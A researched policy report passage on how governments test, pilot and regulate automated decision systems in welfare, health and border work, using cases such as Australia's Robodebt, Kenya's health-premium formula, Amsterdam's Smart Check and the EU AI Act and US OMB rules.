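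A sample of several thousand is expensive mainly because someone has to establish the right answer in each case. The office can reduce the cost by reviewing only the refusals, since approved claims can't include wrongful refusals. The reviewers should not know which decisions involved the software. If an agency handles 100,000 claims a year, tolerating a rise of one percentage point could mean up to 1,000 more people wrongly refused each year, so the choice of d deserves at least as much debate as the choice of software.

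### Who can consent for a group

The women in the Swedish trial learned about it from their screening invitations. They could opt out and have two radiologists read their images as usual. An ethics authority waived written consent. An agency testing welfare or border software could offer people the same choice by telling them about the trial and handling their cases the old way on request. They would still be a captive population in other respects, but they could refuse the experiment without giving up anything.

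This is harder when an agency randomises whole offices or camps, because a person may be unable to avoid a system that everyone around her uses. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they randomise hospitals or villages. Their main guide, the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (2012), contains 15 recommendations.

The Statement first covers who counts as a research participant. In a trial of age-estimation software, the participants would include both the teenagers and the officers, whose work the researchers are manipulating. Researchers should get participants' consent, if necessary after randomising the groups but before anything happens to the participants. An ethics committee may waive consent if the trial would otherwise be infeasible and the risk is minimal. Shadow mode could often meet the minimal-risk condition if the data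 were secure. A live trial of software that can send a child to adult accommodation could meet it only if the agency added enough protection to make the risk very small, for example by never letting the software's output count against anyone.

Researchers also often approach a gatekeeper, someone who represents a group or organisation, such as a village chief or the head of a hospital. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* argues for limiting what gatekeepers may decide. Under the Statement, a gatekeeper with legitimate authority can permit the group to take part but cannot consent for its members. So the manager of a refugee camp could refuse to let researchers test an iris scanner, but even with his permission, the researchers would still need the refugees' consent or a valid waiver.

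In aid and border work, the obvious gatekeeper is often the agency that wants the system, so its permission gives the people affected little protection. A committee elected by refugees would be better placed to speak for a camp. Teenagers arriving at a border have no similar representative, though a children's charity or an independent guardian might come closest. The Statement recommends consulting the affected group about the study's design and says that people in the comparison group should not lose any effective service they would have had without the trial.

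The Statement was written for health research, and its drafters acknowledged that too few of them came from poorer countries. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* applies it to two trials in such countries to find gaps that a revision should address. The Statement doesn't apply to a ministry that installs risky software in every office without studying the effects.

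## How a pilot becomes the default without an evaluation

Public agencies seldom run trials like these. Many start with a pilot instead, and the pilot can become the normal way of handling cases before anyone has measured how it affects people. This can happen without anyone deciding against an evaluation. The agency starts small under lighter rules, judges the pilot by the number of cases handled or the money saved, and then extends it to everyone, which leaves no comparison group. By then the agency has contracts to honour and fewer staff who know the old procedure. Managers overrule warnings, and a change in the law may make the system permanent. Few systems go through all these steps, and some skip the pilot.

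### Pilots under lighter rules

In 2025, Frontex, the European Union's border agency, coordinated a 60-day pilot of surveillance drones on Bulgaria's border with Turkey. The drones sent live video to a command centre, where operators received alerts about movement on the ground. According to Pulitzer Center's *American AI Arrives on Fortress Europe's Borders* (2025), the European Commission considers research pilots outside the full legal framework. Niovi Vavoula, who studies cyber policy at the University of Luxembourg, objects that a test on real people is no longer purely research. Frontex says the pilot had comprehensive safeguards, but the journalists' requests for details were refused.

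Shield AI, which makes the drones, reported a "significant reduction" in irregular crossings. Frontex agreed that crossings had fallen, but neither organization would say by how much. Even an exact figure would not distinguish smugglers who gave up from refugees who never got the chance to ask for asylum.

There is a reasonable case for lighter rules when a pilot is short and produces evidence, because an agency that had to complete every legal assessment before a three-month test might never test anything. But some pilots are neither short nor public. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes an Oregon pilot of software that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. The pilot had been running for four years when the state halted it, two weeks after a critical news story. Pittsburgh tested crime-prediction software for more than a year before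 the public learned of it.

### Robodebt and the measure of success

Australia did pilot its Robodebt scheme, and the results should have ended the scheme. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period and treated any excess over the reported amounts as undeclared.

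Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when he truthfully reports no income. His annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year. The software therefore counts $500 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when he was on benefits, and the department demands some of his benefits back.

For years before Robodebt, the department matched tax and benefit records, and staff investigated discrepancies, reviewing about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy alone could produce a debt. The burden of proof moved to claimants, some of whom had to reconstruct their earnings from five years earlier.

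The pilot started too late to inform the decision to go ahead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that a cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, dates the start of the pilot to April. By then, ministers had already put the expected savings in the budget and approved a proposal that did not mention averaging, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law.

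*Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the inquiry's account of the pilot. The pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 possible overpayments the department planned to examine would have led to such debts.

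Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a false debt counted as much as a real one as long as the department expected to collect it. In 2016 they told the minister that the scheme was achieving unprecedented numbers of reviews, but left out their own staff's concerns. The government twice extended the scheme to cover more years. By late 2016 the department was starting about as many reviews in a week as its staff had once carried out in a year.

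An outside review offers little protection if the agency controls what the reviewer sees. Public criticism led the department to pause the scheme in January 2017. A whistleblower said that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

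The scheme continued under several names until November 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The inquiry knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

A stopping rule could have prevented most of this. If the department had agreed in advance to abandon the scheme once more than, say, 5% of the pilot's debts proved unsound, it would have had to stop in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from such schemes. This would make inflated estimates easier to challenge, but an agency can forecast its savings correctly and still take the money from people who don't owe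 it.

### Kenya's health premiums

In October 2024, Kenya began using an algorithm to set the price of public health insurance for people without payslips, who make up about 83% of its workforce, apparently without piloting it first. Under the old system, these workers could choose to join for a flat 500 shillings a month. Now they must enrol with the new Social Health Authority and pay 2.75% of their household's income, which the authority estimates because it has no record of what they earn.

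It uses a proxy means test, a method that economists at the World Bank helped to develop in the 1990s for deciding which households were poor enough to get aid. Officials ask about things that tend to go with wealth, such as the roof, the toilet and whether the household owns a radio. Kenya's version uses 43 of these traits. Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* explains that the formula is an ordinary linear regression, based on a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households:

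log(spending per person) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₃x₄₃

Each x is a household's answer to a question, and each w is the weight that makes the formula fit the survey best. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights. The formula estimates spending rather than income because people report spending more reliably.

The government published a formula in March 2024 but not the list of traits. According to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, the authority released the list only after journalists complained to the country's Ombudsman. It did not release the weights, so the journalists calculated their own from 80% of the survey households and tested them on the other 20%.

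### Why the formula overcharges the poorest

A regression gives the same estimate to every household with the same answers, and that estimate is close to the group's average. It therefore overestimates the spending of households that are poorer than they look, such as one that owns a decent house but whose owner has lost his job. The formula is especially likely to overestimate the spending of the poorest households in the country, because even those that look poor get an estimate that reflects better-off households with similar answers. It tends to underestimate the spending of the richest.

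How far the estimates shrink towards the average depends on R², the share of the variation in spending that the formula explains. On the log scale, a household's predicted distance from the average is typically R² times its true distance. The journalists' version had an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. The table applies the rural figure to invented households, assuming that average spending is 10,000 shillings a month, spending follows a bell curve on the log scale, and a household one standard deviation above average spends 1.8 times as much as the average one.

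| True spending per month | Typical estimate | Charge compared with the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5,800 | 91% too high |
| 5,500 | 7,600 | 38% too high |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Correct |
| 18,200 | 13,200 | 28% too low |
| 33,200 | 17,400 | 48% too low |

Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in the real data. The formula overestimated spending for 80% of the poorest households and got it right for 16%. It underestimated spending for more than 60% of the richest. Of the households in the poorest 40%, it placed 39% above that group. Of those in the poorest 25%, it placed more than half above that group.

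These figures come from a reconstruction, so the authority's own version may differ somewhat. However, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), academics at three universities reviewed the work. The test also used answers given to survey staff, but people registering for insurance fill in the form themselves and may answer differently.

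An exclusion error of 39% is not unusual for this method. The survey-based formula in Togo would have missed 37% of the poorest people in a national programme. But a person missed in Togo would have gone without a cash payment, whereas a person missed in Kenya gets a bill and may have to go without treatment if she can't pay it. The same error rate does more harm in Kenya, so a formula that is good enough for handing out cash may not be good enough for setting compulsory charges.

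### Warnings before the launch

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the journalists that the government knew it had to choose which errors to reduce. It chose to classify the rich correctly, which meant overcharging more of the poor. He reasoned that a rich person whose bill is too low will never report it, but a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal.

This argument is sensible if appeals work, since it leaves each error to someone with a reason to correct it. But it puts the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, appealed through the automated line and got a refusal with no explanation.

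IDinsight examined the system before the launch and called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey included too few very poor households and predated several economic shocks. IDinsight warned that without new data the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay. According to Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, IDinsight delivered its final report days before the launch and proposed adjustments that, by its own estimate, improved predictions for low-income households by 7%. IDinsight could not say how accurate the adjusted system would be.

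When the journalists tested the adjustments on the 2021 survey, the share of households in the correct payment band fell from 54% to 47%. The test is inconclusive because IDinsight had collected newer data and the old survey was part of the problem. But the authority could not have known that the adjustments would help. In November 2025, it said it was still using the original formula.

Sources also told The Elephant that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had raised concerns, and that officials inside the health ministry had resisted. One said the system "was bulldozed through" because President William Ruto wanted the reform ready in months when it needed years. An engineer recalled the government asking whether the model could be made to bring in more money. The authority did not respond to the journalists' questions.

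Defenders of the formula can point out that it at least applies the same rules to everybody. In an earlier Kenyan programme of free insurance for poor households, examined in KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Who Is Poor?*, many counties relied on community leaders to choose the recipients, and some leaders favoured political supporters. Only 48% of the 882,291 households enrolled completed biometric registration, and many did not know they were covered.

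It is now hard to tell whether the formula works better than the old flat fee. More than 20 million people have registered, but only about 5 million pay regularly. Some of the rest may be unable to afford their bills, and others may have been put off by reports of fraud or by the authority's unpaid debts to hospitals. The government introduced the formula everywhere at once. If it had kept the flat fee in some randomly chosen counties for a year, it could have compared how many people paid and how many got treatment under each system.

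### Why going back becomes expensive

An agency that has rolled out a system has usually changed other things to fit it, which makes the system harder to withdraw. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received. When a court ruled against it, Johnson and colleagues write, officials had to scramble to develop another assessment and train staff to use it. The American eating disorder charity that adopted the chatbot Tessa had dismissed its helpline staff shortly before the chatbot's bad advice became public, so it could not simply send people back to the helpline. Kenya's algorithm is part of a digital health project worth more than 100 billion shillings. If the Australian government had withdrawn its system, it would have had to replace the savings it had already counted.

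Under the basic rule, an agency should start only if p is greater than H/(H + B). Once the system is running, stopping it costs S, so carrying on is the better choice whenever pB − (1 − p)H is greater than −S. This gives

p > (H − S) / (H + B).

Suppose a system does 9 units of harm if it fails and 1 unit of good if it works. The threshold for starting it is a 90% chance that it works. If removing it would do 4 units of harm, the threshold for continuing is only 50%. An agency that has put the chance at 60% all along should not have started the system, but is now right to keep it, because removing it would do even more harm.

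If the agency counts only a ninth of the harm because the rest falls on other people, H falls from 9 to 1 and the threshold for continuing becomes negative, so the agency would continue no matter how strong the evidence of failure was.

Agencies can keep S low by planning before the launch to leave some offices on the old procedure, keep enough trained staff to take cases back, avoid long contracts and delay counting the savings. These measures cost money during the pilot, before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

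### How US border pilots became permanent

Congress first ordered a system for recording the entry and exit of foreign travellers in 1996. It later pressed for biometric checks, which for departing travellers now mostly means comparing a new photograph with those in government records. For at least a decade, regulations allowed the government to require biometrics from departing foreigners only in pilots. These could run at land crossings and at no more than 15 airports and seaports, according to Biometric Update's *New CBP rule paves the way for nationwide biometric exit system*. The regulations set no date by which the pilots had to end or produce a result.

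The Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), a final rule published in the Federal Register on 27 October 2025, removed the limits. BAL's *DHS issues final rule with request for comments expanding biometric collection* (2025) quotes the department as saying the rule would "remove the references to pilot programs and the port limitation". Since 26 December 2025, the government has been able to photograph all foreigners leaving the country from any authorised departure point. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit program* adds that the rule dropped exemptions based on age.

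The rollout did include some testing. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the airport system met its accuracy targets but was photographing only about 80% of the passengers it should have, short of its 97% target. Congress had decided long before the pilots that it wanted such a system, so the department was not free to drop the idea if the pilots went badly.

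But a correct match is a surrogate measure. A main reason to check departures is to find out who has overstayed a visa, and the government already gets passenger lists from airlines. An impact evaluation would measure how many overstays the photographs reveal that the lists miss, and how many travellers the system wrongly stops or records as still in the country. Evaluators could have made that comparison during the pilots, when for years some ports used the checks and others did not, but they can't once every port uses them.

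American citizens may decline the photograph, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens*. Officers therefore still need another way to check identities at the same gates. The government denies that alternative to noncitizens, who can't vote.

### Why a rollout attracts less objection than a trial

Officials who want to avoid controversy have a reason to skip the trial. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues published 16 studies in which nearly 6,000 people judged imaginary decisions. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that he printed the steps on doctors' badges, others that he put them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other and compared the results. People thought the experiment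 was less appropriate than either policy, even though nobody knew which policy was better. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion".

Robert Mislavsky and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that people rate an experiment only as highly as whichever of its two options they like less. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 4 but the experiment averages 3, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves. Meyer's group responded by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment, and found that a substantial share rated the experiment below even the policy they liked least. In 2023, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that the aversion did not seem to generalise to other situations. So some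 people object to experiments under some conditions, but nobody has established how common this is.

The scenarios are also milder than the decisions in aid and welfare. Few people would object to a safety poster, but many would object to a fraud score with or without a trial. The finding still helps explain the complaints about the randomised water disconnections in Nairobi. A trial makes it obvious that officials don't know which option is better and that some people may get the worse one. When everyone gets the same untested system, people don't see their neighbours treated differently.

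A manager may conclude that a rollout is safer for the agency than a trial. A rollout usually avoids the ethics review that a trial would need, and it has no comparison group whose results could later embarrass anyone. This advantage can be temporary, as in Kenya, where people became angry once they saw their bills.

### How Amsterdam stopped

Amsterdam took a different course with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and have a larger share of them find real problems. It also had reason for caution, because in a recent national scandal over childcare benefits, the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government had resigned.

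The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city first tested it in shadow mode on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that in this test the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

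The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do, and found that their biases differed from the model's and that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. The data scientists then changed the weight given to different groups in the training data until most of the model's bias by nationality disappeared.

In mid-2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model had to treat applicants without bias and detect problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. The model failed both tests. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding real problems, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs,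 ended the project.

The decision was clear, but the results were less so. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people partly because the city had set the cutoff too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. A higher cutoff could have fixed the excess flagging. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but this may have been due to chance. If the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

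Accounts also differ on whether there was a proper comparison. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. This was enough to end the project because the city required proof that the model did not discriminate. In Australia, by contrast, the department kept Robodebt running until critics had proved it unlawful.

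Several other things made it easier to stop the pilot. In *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city had publicly promised to determine at the end "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens". The pilot lasted only a few months, so the caseworkers were still there to take the work back. The city had built the model itself for about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant's review, and had no large supplier to pay off. It had also given the code to journalists, which would have made a bad result hard to hide. A politician made the decision and had to defend it before the city council.

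Applicants still faced an unfair system after the city stopped the project, because it went back to caseworkers whose own bias it had measured. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. In March 2022, an advisory council that included welfare recipients had asked the city to drop the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued for more than another year before dropping it.

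### What is known about why systems end

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, 24 of which had been abandoned in at least one place. In most of those cases the organisation chose to drop the algorithm, often after press coverage or an independent audit, and few organisations explained why. Systems that the people affected used directly, such as chatbots, ended sooner than those that officials used on other people, who might not know the software existed. Stand-alone products were easier to drop than software built into an agency's procedures.

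Courts can end a system too, but slowly. After an algorithm cut the care of disabled people in Idaho, their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement. Most organisations that dropped a system did not review the decisions it had already influenced. Some suppliers kept selling the same product elsewhere.

In 2022, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab examined 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. The most common reasons included protest, press criticism, legal action and doubts within government about whether the system worked. So agencies sometimes act on evidence of failure, though in the best-known cases they ignored it.

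Many pilots also end quietly. Booth (2025) reports in *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'* that British ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system, including ones meant to speed up disability payments and improve job centres. Officials acknowledged that such systems were difficult to make reliable and to test thoroughly. Most of these tools were meant to help staff or improve services, so they may be weak evidence of what happens to software that is expected to recover money.

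Nobody appears to have measured how often pilots become permanent without an evaluation. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, 24 of 40 systems were abandoned, but they chose cases that had drawn protest and left enough documents to study, so the 60% rate can't be applied to public algorithms in general. Redden's group looked only at systems that had been paused or cancelled, and Robodebt and Kenya's formula are well known because they went badly.

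Suppose governments start 1,000 pilots, drop 700 and make 300 permanent without an evaluation. Of those 300, 30 become scandals. Someone who studied only the scandals would find that all 30 pilots had become permanent, when the true rate was 30%. To measure the rate, researchers would have to list every pilot at its start and follow all of them for several years. Public registers like the Dutch one could supply that list if agencies had to enter every pilot before its first live case. Each entry would have to state an end date and the result that would stop the pilot.

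## What laws and government rules require before deployment

European Union law already requires something close to such a register. A supplier that tests high-risk AI on real people must register the test and normally end it within six months. In the United States, a federal agency can exempt a pilot from most safeguards without setting an end date. Neither government generally requires an impact evaluation before an AI pilot becomes the default. An older American law requires one for experiments in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

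### What the European Union asks of suppliers and agencies

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The same applies to software that helps officials examine asylum claims or assess the risk a traveller poses. A fraud score that can lead an office to stop someone's payments would therefore usually count as high-risk. Software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents, can be exempt from the high-risk category if it doesn't profile people.

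The supplier has to identify risks, check its data for bias, and test the software against measures and pass marks chosen in advance. It must also tell buyers how accurate the software is. Before first use, a public agency has to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, who will supervise the software, and how people can complain.

The supplier chooses the pass marks, which have to suit the software's purpose. The Act sets no maximum error rate and does not require suppliers to compare the software with how staff handled cases before. A single limit would make little sense in a law that covers both exam marking and asylum. Technical standards may eventually add some detail. For now, a supplier could decide that wrongly refusing 5% of eligible claimants is acceptable, even if caseworkers without the software wrongly refuse only 2%.

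Suppliers of benefits and asylum software check their own compliance and sign a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside check. The agency deploying a system sends the results of its rights assessment to a national regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval, whereas a drug company must wait for the FDA's. Regulators can demand documents, order a system's withdrawal and impose fines, but mostly after the system is in use. The public will find it hard to help regulators because entries for migration, asylum and border systems go into a section of the EU's database that is closed to the public.

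These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It also made self-exemption less visible, because a supplier that considers its software too minor to be high-risk no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database. The supplier must still register the software and keep a written assessment for regulators.

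### Europe's long exemption for existing systems

Systems already in use get more time.

| Benefits, asylum or border system | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| New type, first supplied on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Type first supplied before that date, with no significant change in design | 2 August 2030, if meant for public authorities |
| Type first supplied before that date, then significantly redesigned | When the redesign takes effect |
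| Part of a large EU migration or police database, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The databases in the last row include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints and facial images, and the system that records when foreign travellers enter and leave.

The exemption in the second row applies to a type of system, so it also covers copies supplied later. If a company supplies a fraud score to one Spanish town in November 2027, a Polish ministry could buy the same version in 2029 and use it without meeting the high-risk duties until August 2030. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including changes that would reduce errors.

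Giving agencies time is arguably fair, because withdrawing every older system at once could interrupt payments and leave cases undecided. But the lawmakers could have required agencies to measure the error rates of those systems while they kept running.

### A right to refuse the test but not the system

The Act is stricter about tests on real cases. Under the European Union's *Article 60*, a supplier must get the regulator's approval for a testing plan, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. The supplier must be able to reverse or disregard the software's output. Regulators supervise the test under *Article 76* (2024) and can suspend or end it.

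The European Union's *Article 61* (2024) requires that people give free and informed consent before taking part in a test, and that they can withdraw at any time without disadvantage. A benefits office that joined such a test would have to keep its old procedure running for anyone who said no.

An asylum seeker may still agree to a test because he fears that refusing will count against him, despite any assurance on the form. The Act requires special protection for test subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. This would cover a teenager at the border, but not an adult who is vulnerable because he depends on the agency's decision.

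In law enforcement, suppliers can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must then not harm the people involved, and the supplier must delete their personal data afterwards. Shadow mode is the surest way to avoid harm, but deleting the data could make it difficult to find out later whether the software was right. The Act defines law enforcement in terms of crime, so an office deciding ordinary asylum claims could not normally use this exception.

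The right to refuse ends once the supplier finishes testing and the agency deploys the system, so a claimant who declines six months of testing can then be subject to the same software for years. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties on finished systems but kept August 2026 as the start date for the testing rules. Until December 2027, an agency may therefore face fewer AI-specific rules if it deploys a system without a formal test than if it joins one, although data protection law applies either way.

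### The American rules and their exits

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that detects benefit fraud, assesses the risk posed by asylum seekers or recognises faces for law enforcement is presumed to be high-impact.

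For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight, ways to give feedback and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. The impact assessment must state the expected benefit compared with existing agency processes, which is the closest any of these general AI rules comes to requiring a counterfactual. But an agency can support that comparison with "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements, so a written argument might be enough.

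The agency mostly checks itself. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. OMB can ask to see the paperwork, but the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights. Unlike the 2024 memorandum it replaced, it also does not require agencies to let people choose a human alternative where practicable.

M-25-21 is much stricter than the European Act on existing systems. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for all high-impact AI, old or new, and had to stop using any system that did not comply.

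However, an agency can avoid some or all of the practices in several ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

An agency can also exempt a system from the minimum practices by calling it a pilot. This exemption is in section 4(a)(i) of the memorandum's appendix, although OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) refers agencies to 4(a)(ii), which covers waivers. The pilot must have "limited scale and duration", and the chief AI officer must certify it. People must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum length or number of people,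 and the pilot doesn't have to produce any evidence. These terms might not have stopped the biometric exit pilots, which ran for at least a decade.

Finally, an agency can decide that a system on the presumed list isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this for 46 uses of AI, while listing 51 as high-impact. One of the 46 is a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers find people. DHS argues that the tool only produces addresses and is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be true of the decision to deport someone, but the addresses can determine whom officers visit.

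Labels can change after deployment too. DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that a licence-plate tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), operational since September 2025, was now listed as a pilot. The tool's entries on safeguards, all previously "in progress", had disappeared. ICE may have scaled the tool back, but it gave no explanation.

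A system can run for a long time before such rules affect it. According to the same update, ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond.

### Mobile Fortify

ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, is a useful test of M-25-21 because DHS accepted that the app was high-impact and did not call it a pilot. An officer photographs someone with a phone, and the app searches government records for possible matches. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*, DHS acknowledged in its privacy screening that the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

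DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* records that ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after the memorandum came out. The inventory, published in January 2026, still listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process as "in progress". ICE also stated that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the app's models, which belong to another DHS agency, Customs and Border Protection.

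Vought told agencies to complete the impact assessment before deploying a high-impact system, and this one was new. ICE could argue that it had until April to document all this, but a test finished eight months after launch cannot serve as a threshold for launching.

*Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), sent by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups, complains that ICE never did a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. The department had relied on a shorter screening instead.

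Testing matters here because the app can draw on so many images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the underlying databases hold more than 1.2 billion. If the app compared a new face with all of them, and the chance of wrongly matching any two images were one in a billion, someone who isn't in the databases would have about a 70% chance of matching somebody, by the formula used earlier for iris scans. The real figure could be far lower, because the app may search only part of the collection and many images show the same person, but an agency that has not tested the models doesn't know what it is.

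In June 2026, two months after the deadline, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a face recognition app for checking immigration status. Later that month, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a DHS document outlining the plan. M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so it might not require local police to test the technology or offer appeals.

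FedScoop reported that by July, DHS had generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact systems. It is unclear from that report whether Mobile Fortify met every requirement by the April deadline. Either way, ICE used it on people for months without the evidence that M-25-21 was supposed to secure beforehand.

### Britain's records and Canada's questionnaire

Britain's rules specifically for government AI are mostly policy rather than statute. Departments must publish a transparency record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it, though departments may withhold sensitive information. The government expects records for live pilots as well as finished tools, but nobody has to approve the record before the tool goes live. The requirement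 also covers tools already in use, but a year after it took effect in early 2024, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records.

The AI supplement to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's handbook on evaluation, recommends much better evidence. It advises departments to estimate a system's effects by comparing outcomes with what would have happened without it, using a randomised trial where feasible. A department could ignore this advice and still deploy the system, unless the Treasury made an evaluation a condition of funding.

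British courts have sometimes required evidence where the policies do not. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by using live face recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. The judges did not find that the software was biased. The ruling means that the Home Office must investigate whether age estimation works worse for some groups, but it does not set a limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

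Canada ties its safeguards to the stakes. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before using a new system to make or support decisions about people. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels:

| Level | Likely effects on people | Outside review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor, brief and reversible | None | Software may decide |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert or equivalent review | Software may decide |
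| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert or equivalent review | A person must decide |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two reviews | A person must decide |

Departments must also test their data for bias, publish the results of the questionnaire and give people a way to challenge decisions. The sliding scale follows part of the reasoning behind the basic rule, because the requirements increase with the size of H and the difficulty of reversing it. But the stricter requirements add review and human involvement without requiring a higher probability that the system works.

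The score also depends on the department's own answers. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its score, which would move a system that scored 55% of the maximum from level III to level II. The software would then be allowed to make the final decision. The safeguards might justify this, but the department gets the points for having them, without having to show that they prevented any errors.

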